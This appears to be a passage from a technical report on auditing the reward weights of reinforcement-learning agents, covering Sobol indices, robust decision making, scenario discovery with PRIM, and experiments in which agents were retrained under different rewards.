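Tᵢ ≈ (sum of squared differences in Y over the N pairs) / (2N × Var(Y))

When Y is 0 or 1, the sum counts the pairs in which redrawing one weight changed the behaviour. In the night-driving example, redrawing w₁ changes the behaviour in a quarter of pairs on average, because w₂ must be above 0.5 and w₁ must cross its threshold. Half of 1/4, divided by the variance of 3/16, gives 2/3 as before. The first-order index comes from comparing B with the altered copy of A, since their rows share only weight i. Puy and colleagues tested eight estimators of the total index on random functions with 3 to 100 inputs, and Jansen's was among the most accurate. Some of those functions were built partly from step functions.

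With eight weights and N = 500, this design requires 5,000 policies, and more if runs are repeated to separate the effect of the weights from that of the seed. Even a large random sample can miss a rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears only when ten weights all exceed 0.5, it occurs in one setting in 1,024, and a random sample of 500 settings has only a 39% chance of including one.

### Why the indices do not reveal jumps

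Suppose behaviour Y depends on a single weight w, uniform between 0 and 1. If Y = w, behaviour changes gradually. If Y is 1 when w is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, it jumps. The first-order and total Sobol indices equal 1 in both cases, because w determines Y. Sobol indices therefore show which weights matter, but not whether behaviour jumps as those weights change.

Very different interactions can also have the same indices. If a behaviour appears whenever w₁ exceeds w₂, the first-order indices are 1/3 and the total indices 2/3, as in the night-driving example. But raising both weights by the same factor produces night driving in that example and has no effect on this behaviour.

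The indices also show only shares of the variance, not its size. If deliveries vary between 9.9 and 10 and one weight causes all of that variation, its index is 1, even though the variation hardly matters. This is partly why Saltelli and colleagues generally recommend an uncertainty analysis alongside the sensitivity analysis.

Variance is a poor summary when training runs fall into separate clusters, and distribution-based indices do not rely on it. Borgonovo's delta measures how much the whole probability distribution of Y changes, on average, when the auditor learns the value of one weight. PAWN uses the largest gap between cumulative distributions, and *Global Sensitivity Analysis Report* describes it as robust with relatively small samples.

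The delta and PAWN indices cannot reliably detect a jump in the behaviour measure Y, because both stay the same under any transformation of Y that preserves the order of its values. For example, a measure that equals the reward weight w up to 0.5 and w + 10 above it jumps by 10 at w = 0.5. It puts the outcomes in the same order as Y = w does, so the two measures have identical delta and PAWN values.

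A scatterplot of Y against w would show that jump. With several weights, though, averaging over the others can hide jumps. If a behaviour appears only when w₁ exceeds w₂, its probability at each w₁ is w₁, so a plot of the average against w₁ is a straight line. The auditor can avoid this by drawing a separate curve for each setting of the other weights, which would give each curve a visible step at w₁ = w₂.

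To test directly for a jump, the auditor must train more agents. The auditor takes two settings with different behaviour, trains an agent at the midpoint, keeps the half in which behaviour changes more, and repeats. The original delivery robot makes 10 deliveries at w = 0.8 and 7 at w = 1.3. After four halvings the interval is about 0.03 wide, but the difference is still 3 deliveries. If the best number of deliveries were 10/w, the difference would roughly halve each time. This search can mistake a narrow smooth transition for a jump if it stops too early, and close to a tie it needs repeated runs.

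### When the weights sum to one

The standard decomposition assumes that the inputs are independent, but weights that sum to 1 are not. With two such weights, either one determines the other. If behaviour depends on them at all, both first-order indices are 1, so the shares of variance add up to 200%. Both total indices are 0, because fixing one weight also fixes the other.

When the weights must sum to 1, every total index is 0, however many weights there are and whatever the agent does. An auditor who fixed every weight with a total index of 0 would therefore fix them all. The sampling design also fails, because replacing one column of A produces rows that no longer sum to 1.

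Since only the ratios between weights affect the optimal policy, the auditor can set one reference weight to 1 and draw the logarithms of the others independently, so that the sensitivity indices keep their usual meaning. Some training algorithms require the overall size of the weights to stay constant, in which case the auditor can rescale each set of weights just before training. Zero has no logarithm, so the auditor has to test weights of exactly zero separately.

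The results depend on which weight is the reference. Suppose a behaviour depends only on whether the breakage weight exceeds the noise weight. With noise as the reference, the breakage weight has an index of 1. With deliveries as the reference, and the breakage and noise weights varied over the same range, each has a first-order index of 1/3. Both results are correct, but they concern different ratios. A component with a natural unit, such as deliveries, makes a good reference.

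Shapley effects, which come from a rule for dividing the gains of cooperation, are an alternative that allows dependent weights. If the weights are revealed one at a time, each weight's Shapley effect is the extra share of variance it explains when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The effects always add up to 1, and two weights that sum to 1 get half each.

A weight that has no effect on behaviour can still have a nonzero Shapley effect. Suppose the weights on deliveries, breakages and noise are uniformly distributed over all combinations that sum to 1, and the agent's behaviour depends only on whether the breakage weight exceeds the delivery weight. The noise weight still gets a Shapley effect of about 15%, because the noise and breakage weights together determine the delivery weight. If the inputs are instead the log-ratios of the breakage and noise weights to the delivery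 weight, noise correctly gets 0. Log-ratios are the better choice when one weight is a natural reference.

Other researchers have extended Sobol indices to dependent inputs. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) defines indices that do not assume independence and match the usual ones when the inputs are independent. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) calculates four indices per input to separate its own influence from the influence it shares with correlated inputs. When weights sum to 1, however, no weight can vary while the others stay fixed, so the indices that exclude shared influence are all 0.

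### The chosen ranges affect the answer

A Sobol index depends on the ranges of the weights as well as on the agent. In the night-driving example, the indices change with the range of w₂ even though the robot responds to the weights in the same way. Narrowing that range from 0–1 to 0.4–1 lowers the first-order index of w₂ from 1/3 to 1/7 and raises that of w₁ to 5/7. If the range starts at 0.5, the index of w₂ falls to 0 and that of w₁ rises to 1.

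Published ranges for reward weights can be very uneven. *MAT-Agent* varied its weight on accuracy from 0.4 to 1.6 but its weight on stability only from 1.0 to 1.2. If accuracy appeared more influential in a sensitivity analysis over these ranges, its wider range could be the reason.

The shape of the distribution also matters. Suppose an auditor draws weights from 0.1 to 10 times their original value, the range in the humanoid study. If the draws are uniform, only 9% fall below the original value, but if they are uniform on a logarithmic scale, half do. A switch in behaviour just below the original weight would look minor under uniform draws and important under log-uniform ones. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, point out that the user has to specify these distributions and that the indices are useful only if they are robust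 to errors in the distributions chosen.

An analyst can choose ranges for the reward weights that produce a convenient answer, a risk that Saltelli and colleagues discuss. An auditor could guard against this by setting the ranges before training, based on weightings that informed people defend, and then recalculating the indices under other plausible ranges. If the original ranges were wide enough, the auditor can do this by giving some existing runs more importance than others, without training new policies.

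### Country and university rankings as a precedent

Statisticians have long studied disputed weights in composite indicators, which combine several measures into one score, often by a weighted sum. The Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, education and income. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe an approach that some of them proposed in 2005. The analyst varies the weights, the treatment of missing data and the method of combining the measures, and studies how much these choices affect the results. An audit of reward weights could use the same approach.

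The 2013 paper takes the weights as given and calculates how much each measure contributes to differences in the final score. In its main example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variance in the total and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the others, but the shares must add up to 100%.) Giving the measures equal variances does not equalise their influence if some are correlated. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has a first-order index of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications.

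Real indices show similar gaps between weight and importance. The 2009 Human Development Index gave its four measures weights from 11% to 33%, but their first-order sensitivity indices were all between 0.78 and 0.84 because the measures were strongly correlated. In a sustainability index, two groups of measures had equal weights, but fixing one group would have removed about two-thirds of the index's variance, and fixing the other less than a tenth. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would give each measure its stated importance. For four of the five indices they tested, some of these weights would have had to be negative.

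An auditor can do the same calculation on an agent's recorded episodes, with episodes in place of countries and reward components in place of measures. If a component barely varies between episodes, it contributes little to the differences in total reward that the agent learns from, even if its weight is large. Under GRPO, a component that is the same for every response in a group has no effect on that group's training signal. This check takes little compute and can show that a component's stated weight is a misleading guide to its influence.

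The analogy with country rankings fails when the weights change, because an agent retrained with the new weights produces new data. A statistician who reweights a ranking can recalculate the scores from the same data, since the new weights don't change the countries' life expectancies. A closer parallel would be to publish a new university ranking, wait for universities to adapt to it and then measure them again. Paruolo and colleagues mention that policy makers might merge universities because a popular league table favours large ones.

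The ranking approach therefore corresponds to a fixed-policy audit. *GRACE-DS* (2026) ran an analysis of this kind, rescoring 3,360 recorded attempts at data-science tasks under several sets of weights to test whether its conclusions depended on the weights.

### Applications to trained agents

Computing Sobol indices for designer-chosen reward weights, with a new policy trained for each combination of weights, is still mostly a proposal. Researchers have used global methods on related questions. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) calculates Sobol indices for the observations that a trained policy receives, to find which scales of the flow it responds to. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studies settings of the training algorithm, such as the learning rate. Most algorithms were sensitive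 mainly to one to three settings, but which ones often varied by dataset. If reward weights follow the same pattern, screening could exclude most of them from further analysis, but an auditor would have to repeat the screening for each new environment.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full application in *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*. They studied generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object step by step and learn to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. They trained a set of networks on different versions of the reward, summarised each version in a few numbers, and fitted a polynomial, called a surrogate, that predicts the policy from those numbers. The surrogate's coefficients give the Sobol indices directly, without the N(k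 + 2) design.

Two of their tests varied something like reward weights. In a small grid world, each of four zones had one of five reward levels, giving 625 combinations. In a continuous version, the reward was a sum of three bumps with random heights. In both tests, a surrogate fitted to 50 networks closely matched the range of policies among 100 others. In the four-zone grid, the rewards had little effect on the first moves and much more on the later decision about where to stop. However, the analysis attributed this variation to combinations such as the overall reward level, whereas a designer would want an index for each weight.

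The researchers' main applications varied the data used to learn a reward. In one, networks chose the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and each reward came from a model trained on a different 30% of the experiments. The choice of additive varied 2.5 times as much as the choice of catalyst, which may be partly because the networks had 24 additives but only four catalysts. When the researchers introduced correlations between the inputs, the Sobol indices became unreliable, as expected from the theory.

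Another experiment showed how the Sobol indices can miss a split in behaviour. A small network wrote arithmetic expressions, and a reward model trained on only 20 labelled examples scored them. The surrogate predicted that the network would be highly confident in stopping under some versions of the reward and only moderately confident under others. These two patterns appeared in the full distribution of predictions but not in the indices. The evidence for the split is limited, because the surrogate's 95% intervals contained the true result only 68% of the time in this experiment.

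GFlowNets are also an easier case than most agents. If two objects have rewards of 1 and 1.01, an ideal GFlowNet produces them almost equally often, and a small change in either reward barely affects how often it produces each. A low-degree polynomial can approximate this gradual response well, but not the abrupt switch of an agent that maximises reward. The success of surrogates fitted to 50 networks is therefore weak evidence that they would work for such agents near a switching point.

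## Robust decision making applied to reward weights

Sobol indices can show a designer that the breakage weight matters more than the noise weight, but the designer still has to deploy one policy while people disagree about how bad a breakage is. Robust decision making, a method that researchers at the American policy institute RAND developed for planning problems such as water supply, starts from the options under discussion. The analyst tests each option in many plausible cases, finds where it fails, and looks for one that performs acceptably across the cases. People don't have to agree beforehand on which case is right.

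### Deep uncertainty and the four-step cycle

The method addresses deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines this as a situation in which the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2017) also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. This wider definition covers reward weights, because two people can expect the same deliveries and breakages from a robot and still want different values of w.

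Lempert and colleagues illustrate the method with a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. The work followed a cycle of four steps:

1. Structure the decision. The agency and its constituents discussed their goals, the actions they could take and the main uncertainties.
2. Generate cases. A computer model calculated the plan's cost in 200 cases, each with different assumptions about climate, water use and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above its original best estimate. The plan failed in 120 cases.
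3. Find vulnerabilities. A statistical search traced the failures to three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3% in the amount soaking into the ground, and larger effects of climate on imported water than the agency expected.
4. Weigh trade-offs. Reviewing the same plan every five years, and correcting it if supply fell behind, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and storage, which failed in 25. Other additions would have removed almost all the failures but were harder to carry out.

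If none of the options is good enough, the analyst returns to the first step with new ones. Lempert and colleagues call this method running the analysis backward, because it starts with a plan and finds the futures in which that plan would fail, instead of predicting the future and then choosing a plan.

### When the weights also produce the plan

In the water study, rainfall affects how well the plan works but doesn't determine what the plan is. Reward weights affect both the policy and its evaluation, because training on one weighting produces a policy that people who favour other weightings then judge. An auditor therefore needs one set of weightings for training candidate policies and another, usually much larger, for scoring them.

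With that change, the same cycle applies to reward weights. The auditor and the people affected agree on behaviour measures and on the range of weightings they consider defensible. The auditor trains candidates at some of those weightings, records each candidate's average result on every goal, and scores the candidate under many weightings. The auditor then searches for weightings under which a candidate's regret is too high, and the people affected compare who would gain and lose from each candidate.

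Training takes almost all the computation. Scoring 20 policies under 10,000 weightings requires 20 training runs and 200,000 weighted sums, and a laptop can do the sums in moments. But the sums can compare only trained policies. If the auditor trained only A, the fast robot, and C, the parked one, A would appear to have no regret at w = 2, where it scores 2 and C scores 0. B, the careful robot, would have scored 5. Regret measured against a list of trained policies is therefore a lower bound, and adding policies to the list can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

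The list also depends on which weightings the auditor trains on. Eker and Kwakkel raise the same problem with a version of robust decision making that uses a search algorithm to generate candidate plans. Its original form optimises plans for one reference scenario, so it can miss a plan that performs slightly worse in that scenario but better in others. They instead selected several scenarios that were troublesome and as different from one another as possible, and optimised plans for each. In a test problem about lake pollution, this produced more robust plans and a wider variety of trade-offs. An auditor could likewise train at widely spaced weightings instead of clustering the runs around the weighting the designer prefers.

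Even that would not produce policy D, the compromise that no value of w selects. In small environments, an algorithm can list every policy that is optimal for some reward in a given set, but the list would also omit D. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) builds on an algorithm of this kind. The auditor has to add candidates like D by changing the form of the reward, as the earlier cap on breakages did.

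Another difference makes the method less powerful for reward weights than for water. The biggest single improvement to the water plan came from checking every five years and adjusting, which works because planners can observe how much rain has fallen. Monitoring can help find the right value of w only if the weight stands for some fact, such as the price of replacing a parcel, and not if shopkeepers and residents simply care about different things.

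### A regret table for the delivery robot

Suppose three groups argue for breakage weights of 0.5, 2 and 8. The table shows each policy's regret at each weight, measured against the best of the four policies at that weight.

| Policy | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | 0 | 3 | 22 | 22 |
| B (careful) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C (parked) | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| D (compromise) | 1.05 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

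For example, at w = 8 the best policy is C, which scores 0, while A scores 10 − 32 = −22. B has the smallest worst-case regret, so it is the minimax-regret choice, although it is the best policy for only one of the three groups.

The largest regret is a crude summary, and knowing the values of w at which each policy fails is often more useful. If a regret above 1.5 counts as failure, A is acceptable for w up to 1.5, D from 0.2 to 1.8, B from 0.5 to 8.5, and C from 5.5 upwards. The three groups could therefore all accept B without agreeing on w.

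Regrets under different weightings are arguably in different units, and rescaling the weights earlier changed which policy minimax regret selected. The table measures regret in deliveries, because a delivery earns 1 point at every value of w. But a group that wants w = 8 may think that breakages are terrible or that deliveries are worth very little, and how much a loss of 22 deliveries matters to the group depends on which it thinks.

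Dividing each column by its w converts regret into breakages. The largest regrets are then 2.75 for A, 3 for B, 16 for C and 2.1 for D. D is now the robust choice, and B is worse than A.

A common reply is to normalise by dividing each regret by the gap between the best and worst policies at that weight, so that every column runs from 0 to 1 and the choice between deliveries and breakages cancels out. The largest regrets are then 1 for A and C, 0.19 for B and 0.54 for D, so B wins again. But the result depends on which bad policies are on the list. Adding a robot that delivers nothing and breaks 20 parcels a day widens the gaps from 8, 5 and 22 to 18, 45 and 160. D's largest regret, at w = 8, therefore shrinks about sevenfold to 0.074, while B's, at w = 0.5, shrinks by just over half to 0.083. D now wins because of a policy that nobody would deploy. An auditor can reduce this problem by normalising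 only against policies that are best under some defensible weighting, but the choice of scale remains a judgement.

Eker and Kwakkel avoid combining units by calculating the largest regret separately for each goal. This helps when the uncertain quantities change the outcomes. When only the weights are uncertain, each robot's deliveries and breakages are the same in every case, so the calculation only restates those numbers. B makes three fewer deliveries than the best policy for deliveries and breaks one more parcel than the best policy for breakages.

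The best remedy is probably to let each group set a limit on the shortfall it will tolerate. Those who favour w = 0.5 would set their limit under that weighting, and those who favour w = 8 would do the same under theirs. Each limit applies only to one group's scores, so scores don't have to be converted between groups. However, a group can veto everything except its favourite by refusing to tolerate any shortfall.

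### Describing where a policy fails

An auditor can read the failing range off a graph when there is only one weight, but needs an algorithm to find it when there are eight weights and thousands of scored cases. Scenario discovery is a search for simple conditions on the inputs that describe when an option fails. Its most common tool is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method.

PRIM begins with a box that contains every case. It tries removing a thin slice from each side of the box, typically about 5% of the cases, and keeps whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures inside. Then it repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is called patient because the slices are thin, so one bad cut does little harm. This produces a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst picks one.

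Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, judges a box by its density, the proportion of cases inside it that are failures, and its coverage, the proportion of all failures that lie inside it. Small boxes tend to have high density and low coverage, and the software package TMIP-EMAT plots this trade-off. Lempert also asks that the box's description have few enough conditions for people to understand.

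A box sets a separate limit on each input, which suits reward weights poorly. For example, if two weights each lie between 0 and 1 and a policy fails whenever w₁ exceeds w₂, it fails in half of the square of possible weights.

| Description | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The whole square | 0.5 | 1 |
| w₁ above 0.25 and w₂ below 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.875 |
| w₁ above 0.5 and w₂ below 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
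| w₁/w₂ above 1 | 1 | 1 |

A box that contains only failures can cover at most half of them. Three such boxes can cover 75% and seven can cover 87.5%, but a description with seven boxes is no longer simple. The condition on the ratio describes the failure region exactly.

This mismatch also arises beyond the example, because only the ratios between weights affect which policy is optimal. The boundaries between optimal policies therefore all pass through the point where every weight is zero, and most of them slope. For this reason, an auditor should give PRIM the same log-ratios that suit Sobol indices, instead of the raw weights. A single ratio then describes the boundary between two policies that differ in only two components, but usually not the boundary between policies that differ in three. For example, if driving fast gains three deliveries but breaks two more parcels and causes one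 more noise complaint, it is better when 3 times the delivery weight exceeds the noise weight plus 2 times the breakage weight.

*Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations* (Dalal, Han and colleagues, 2013) proposes rotating the inputs before the search so that the sides of a box can follow a sloping boundary. In the example on the square, a 45-degree rotation turns the failing region into a condition on one new axis, w₁ − w₂. However, one rotation cannot match several boundaries with different slopes, and people may find a rotated axis hard to interpret. A shopkeeper can agree or disagree with the statement "Breakages count more than twice as much as deliveries".

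For a fixed list of policies, PRIM is often unnecessary, because the auditor can use the policies' average results to write down the inequality that separates any two of them. A search becomes useful when failure concerns what retrained agents do, such as driving at night, and no formula is available. But each case then requires a training run, and few auditors could run as many cases as the water agency's 200. With few cases, the box can depend heavily on which weightings the auditor happened to draw.

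PRIM can also go wrong with plenty of data. It improves its box step by step, so it can get stuck (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016, *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*). Suppose a robot fails when exactly one of two weights exceeds 0.5. Half of all cases are failures, and so are half of the cases in any thin slice along an edge. No first cut raises the density of failures, so PRIM has no basis for choosing one. Kwakkel and Cunningham's remedy combines boxes from many random samples of the data. With little extra computation, an auditor can also train a few new agents inside and outside the chosen box and check whether it predicts their behaviour.

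### Four statements of the same goals on the Red River

Four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin have to generate electricity, supply farms with water and protect Hanoi from floods. In *Rival framings*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) expressed these goals mathematically in four ways, optimised water-release policies separately for each, and scored the resulting policies under the other three.

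- The worst-case version averaged results over 20 simulated years and optimised the worst of 50 such averages. Its flood component was a damage score that climbed with the fourth power of the water level once the river passed 11.25 metres.
- The percentile version used 1,000 simulations of a single year and optimised the result that only 1% of years would fall short of. For floods it used the highest water level of the year.
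- The expected-value version kept that flood measure but used averages for the other goals.
- The last version added a goal of keeping hydropower steady from year to year.

For each version, a search algorithm produced a set of policies approximating the Pareto front. Quinn and colleagues then scored every policy on the objectives of all four versions, using both the original river flows and a new set 100 times as large.

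The worst-case version reflected the Vietnamese authorities' wish to be conservative about floods, but its policies favoured hydropower. They kept the reservoirs full, which generates more electricity but leaves less room for flood water, and several did not protect Hanoi against a flood of the size expected once in 100 years. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to averaging damage over 20 years, because dry years can mask a severe flood and many small floods can produce the same average damage as one disaster. The steep penalty added to the problem because a few extreme floods dominated the score, and policies that scored well on the original river flows could score poorly on the new ones. The percentile policies protected the city better and even did well on the worst-case version's own damage score, though they generated less electricity.

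Quinn and colleagues compared three policies from the worst-case set: the one with the best hydropower, the one with the best flood score and a compromise between them. All three led to similar water levels in Hanoi, while the corresponding three from the percentile set led to clearly different ones. An auditor who varied only the weights on the goals in the worst-case version would have found that flood risk hardly changed, and might have been reassured. But the problem was the form of the flood component, which changing the weights could not fix.

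Quinn and colleagues avoided weighted sums altogether, partly out of concern that one goal might unexpectedly dominate, so their study provides no evidence about whether behaviour jumps as weights change. The worst-case and percentile versions also differ in several ways, including the penalty, the statistic and the length of the simulations, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these differences. The approach also needed a lot of computing time, with 400,000 hours for the worst-case optimisation and 1.7 million hours for the other three combined.

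### Three worldviews and a polluted lake

The Red River study compared ways of translating goals that everyone shared into technical terms. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, examined a dispute in which the parties disagree about both the goals and the facts. They imagined a town beside a pristine lake, where new development would bring jobs for some residents, harm others and pollute the water. Nobody knows how much pollution would tip the lake into lasting decline.

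Lempert and Turner borrowed three worldviews from a theory in anthropology. Hierarchists trust experts to manage nature within limits, egalitarians regard nature as fragile, and individualists expect it to recover. Each worldview came with its own assumptions about the lake and its own list of outcomes to optimise, such as the health of the lake, total economic output or inequality between old and new jobs. A strategy was a small set of numbers in a rule. In the version for hierarchists and individualists, regulation at each step was

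b(x − x*) + cW

where x is the current pollution, x* is a target, W is a warning that the tipping point is near, and b and c set how strongly the town reacts. Another number set the amount of job training.

The analysis optimised strategies separately for each worldview and then evaluated each strategy under the other worldviews. Lempert describes regret as the distance between a strategy's results and the nearest point on the other worldview's Pareto front. In a table that Lempert and Turner call a utopia–dystopia matrix, each row is one worldview's strategy and each column is a worldview that might turn out to be right. They then introduced a rule, designed to be more acceptable to egalitarians, that holds regulation constant until the economy pollutes less per unit of output, and searched for strategies that did well under several worldviews at once.

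A designer could build the same matrix for reward weights, with rows for the weightings used to produce the policies and columns for the weightings used to judge them. The search for a compromise also resembles the one in D, since both required a new kind of rule and not just a different setting of the old one. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because evidence could in principle settle whether the lake is fragile, as an egalitarian believes, but could not show in the same way that w = 8 is the right weighting. The distance measure combines jobs, money and pollution into a single number, so it depends on their scales much as the robot's regrets did.

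In *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023) repeated the exercise with 49 sets of values instead of the three worldviews. Each set rated four values, such as wealth or the protection of nature, as low, medium or high. Sets that differed only slightly could lead to very different strategies, which looks like the brittleness an audit of reward weights is meant to find.

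There are reasons to discount that result. When Schönwandt and colleagues re-ran the original three worldviews with the same parameters, the resulting strategies differed substantially from Lempert and Turner's. For the egalitarians, the search found one strategy, whereas the original had found a range. They used different optimisation software and did not know the original random seed. They also stopped the search after 10,000 iterations, as in the original study, although their tests suggested that at least 20,000 were necessary and that some searches needed about 80,000. Some of the differences between neighbouring sets of values may therefore come from unfinished searches. They had also adjusted the link between values and objectives to make the objectives more varied. An auditor who trains one agent per weighting and stops early would likewise not know whether a jump in behaviour came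 from the change in weights or from unfinished training.

### Exposing disagreement and settling it

Robust decision making is most useful when it shows people that they are arguing about the wrong thing. In 2007, when the United States Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies had calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that the result depended mainly on two: the chance of a very large attack, and how much a future Congress would pay to victims without insurance. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these victims nothing. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption would have reversed the agencies' conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee, though the claim that the analysis influenced the debate comes from RAND itself.

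An audit of the delivery robot could narrow an argument in a similar way. Residents and shopkeepers who cannot agree on a value for w may only need to agree on whether it lies between 1 and 7, the range in which careful driving is best.

The choice of cases affects how convincing such a finding is. One definition of robustness counts the cases in which a policy's regret stays below some limit. With a limit of 1 point and values of w from 0.1 to 10, B is acceptable in 74% of cases and A in 12% if the auditor spaces the values evenly. If the auditor spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale, A is acceptable in 56% and B in 54%. Largest regret avoids this problem because repeating a case does not change the maximum, but it depends on the most extreme case. The auditor can report both measures.

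Counting cases in this way amounts to assuming that they are equally likely, which many practitioners would deny doing. The method deliberately avoids assigning probabilities, which is sensible when none are available but wastes information when they are. Suppose w is either 0.5 or 8, and the chance of 8 is p. A's average regret is 22p and B's is 1.5(1 − p) + p, so B is better once p exceeds 1/15, or about 7%. A designer who is confident that p is only 1%, and who cares about the average result, should choose A, even though its regret is 22 if w = 8.

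The 7% threshold is useful even to people who cannot agree on p. Lempert and colleagues recommend working backwards this way, asking what one would have to believe to prefer one option to another. However, if the two weights belong to rival groups rather than to one uncertain designer, p stands for how much say each group should have.

A search for options that everyone can tolerate may also produce one that nobody wants. With a regret limit of 8 points, the robot that never leaves the depot would pass at all three weights in the regret table. A tighter limit would exclude it, but when the parties to a dispute have no good common option, they face pressure to loosen the limit until something qualifies.

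In *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, a commentary on Lempert and Turner's study, Linnerooth-Bayer (2021) argues that compromise is still a better aim than consensus. People who change their minds during a workshop typically change back when they return to their communities, so an agreement lasts longer if it does not require shared values. Her example is an Italian town at risk of landslides. Researchers sorted the views from 43 interviews into three broad positions. One favoured natural measures such as parks and trails, another favoured concrete barriers, and the third favoured a cost-benefit approach that might relocate a few homes. Each group designed its own plan with technical experts, and the groups then negotiated a package of measures. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks that Lempert and Turner's method could have helped with the negotiation, but wonders whether its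 mathematical sophistication would exclude ordinary participants.

The town's package combined measures from different plans rather than choosing a midpoint between them. Residents and shopkeepers might likewise settle on a robot that drives slowly past the school and fast everywhere else. If the reward depends only on deliveries and breakages, the designer cannot specify that behaviour by changing w and would have to add a component for speed near the school.

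## What experiments with varied reward weights have found

The delivery robot's switch between policies is a result of the numbers invented for the example. Only a few research groups have retrained real agents under different rewards and reported what changed. In some of their experiments, behaviour hardly changed over a wide range of weights, while in others a modest change in the reward came with a large change in behaviour or a change in the wrong direction.

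### A simulated arm that tolerates most weights

One large study comes from research on human-computer interaction, where simulated users can try out a device before people do. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained 517 policies to control a simulated arm with 26 muscles. In the task they studied most closely, a display shows one of four colours and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button. At each step the agent receives

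r = w_bonus × (1 if it presses the correct button, otherwise 0) − w_distance × distance − w_effort × effort

where distance runs from the fingertip to the button. The researchers tried three formulas for distance and four for effort. They then varied one weight at a time around a baseline of 8 for the bonus and 1 for each of the others, and repeated some of these tests with no effort term.

Without an effort term, agents succeeded in every trial at bonus weights of 0.5, 8, 50 and 100. Large weights only slowed learning, from 12 million steps at a weight of 8 to 24 million at 100. The distance weight also had little effect on success between 0.1 and 10. (The paper's discussion calls this three orders of magnitude, but the weights it lists span two.)

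At a bonus weight of 0.25, however, the agents moved the finger to the right button but usually failed to press it. A plausible reason is that a successful press starts the next trial, which puts the target some distance away again. The distance formula used in this test subtracts up to 0.1 points per step, so a few steps of travel can cancel out a bonus of 0.25. An agent that hovers beside the button avoids this penalty until the trial times out. If this explanation is right, the higher-scoring policy would switch from hovering to pressing at some weight between 0.25 and 0.5. Selder and colleagues trained no agents between those two weights, so a steep but gradual decline in pressing is also possible.

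The researchers varied the effort weight from 0.05 to 20, and agents' success began to fall at around 2 under some of the effort formulas. Above 10, agents trained with three of the four formulas either failed completely or pressed only the nearest button. Under one formula, the arm did not move at all. The formula that penalised only the squared muscle commands allowed the largest weights, so the safe range for the weight depended on the effort formula.

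Removing either the distance term or the bonus reduced success to below 25%, a much larger effect than changing a component's weight a hundredfold. How often a component was awarded also mattered. In a second task, the finger had to follow a moving ball and received the bonus at every step it spent inside the ball. A bonus weight of 8, which worked well for the buttons, made tracking worse, while weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well.

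Some changes in technique don't show up in the success rate. With a low distance weight and no effort term, agents tapped the button with the back of the hand and sometimes needed several attempts. In the tracking task, changing only the distance formula changed whether the finger tended to stay to the left or the right of the ball. Selder and colleagues noticed these differences by watching videos and did not measure how the differences vary with the weights.

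There is also the least evidence where agents failed. For each reward in the button task, the researchers first trained agents from seven starting networks. Because results varied little in most settings, they cut the number to three for rewards without a bonus and one for rewards without a distance term. An auditor would want more repeats near a switching point.

### A large shift after a small change to one reward model

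Xu proved that an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the optimal policy when actions tie, and also looked for such sensitivity in a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model, a neural network that scores responses. Xu trained the model twice on the same prompts in the same proportions. The only difference between the runs was a slight modification to the safety reward model.

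The two trained models scored very differently on a range of safety and human-value tests that differed from the training data. A third model was trained with the original reward models, but on data that left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Its scores also differed substantially from the first model's.

Xu does not report how much the modification changed the safety scores, so this result is weaker evidence than it first appears that small reward changes can matter a great deal in large language models. A large shift in behaviour would be remarkable if the new reward model reversed its preference between two responses in 1% of cases, but unsurprising if it did so in 30%. Even a small average change could be concentrated on borderline requests, which safety tests often examine.

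Xu reports no repeated runs with different seeds, so we can't tell how much two models trained on identical rewards would have differed. Xu says that a second software framework gave comparable training curves and final performance, which suggests that the effect of chance is not overwhelming, but gives no figures. The third model suggests that chance may still matter, because if removing 200 prompts shifts the scores this much, changing the seed might too.

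Even with repeats and a measured change, comparing two rewards could not distinguish a jump from a steep slope. The experiment also changed the form of a reward component rather than its weight. A higher weight would have scaled up all the safety scores together, whereas a modified reward model can raise some and lower others.

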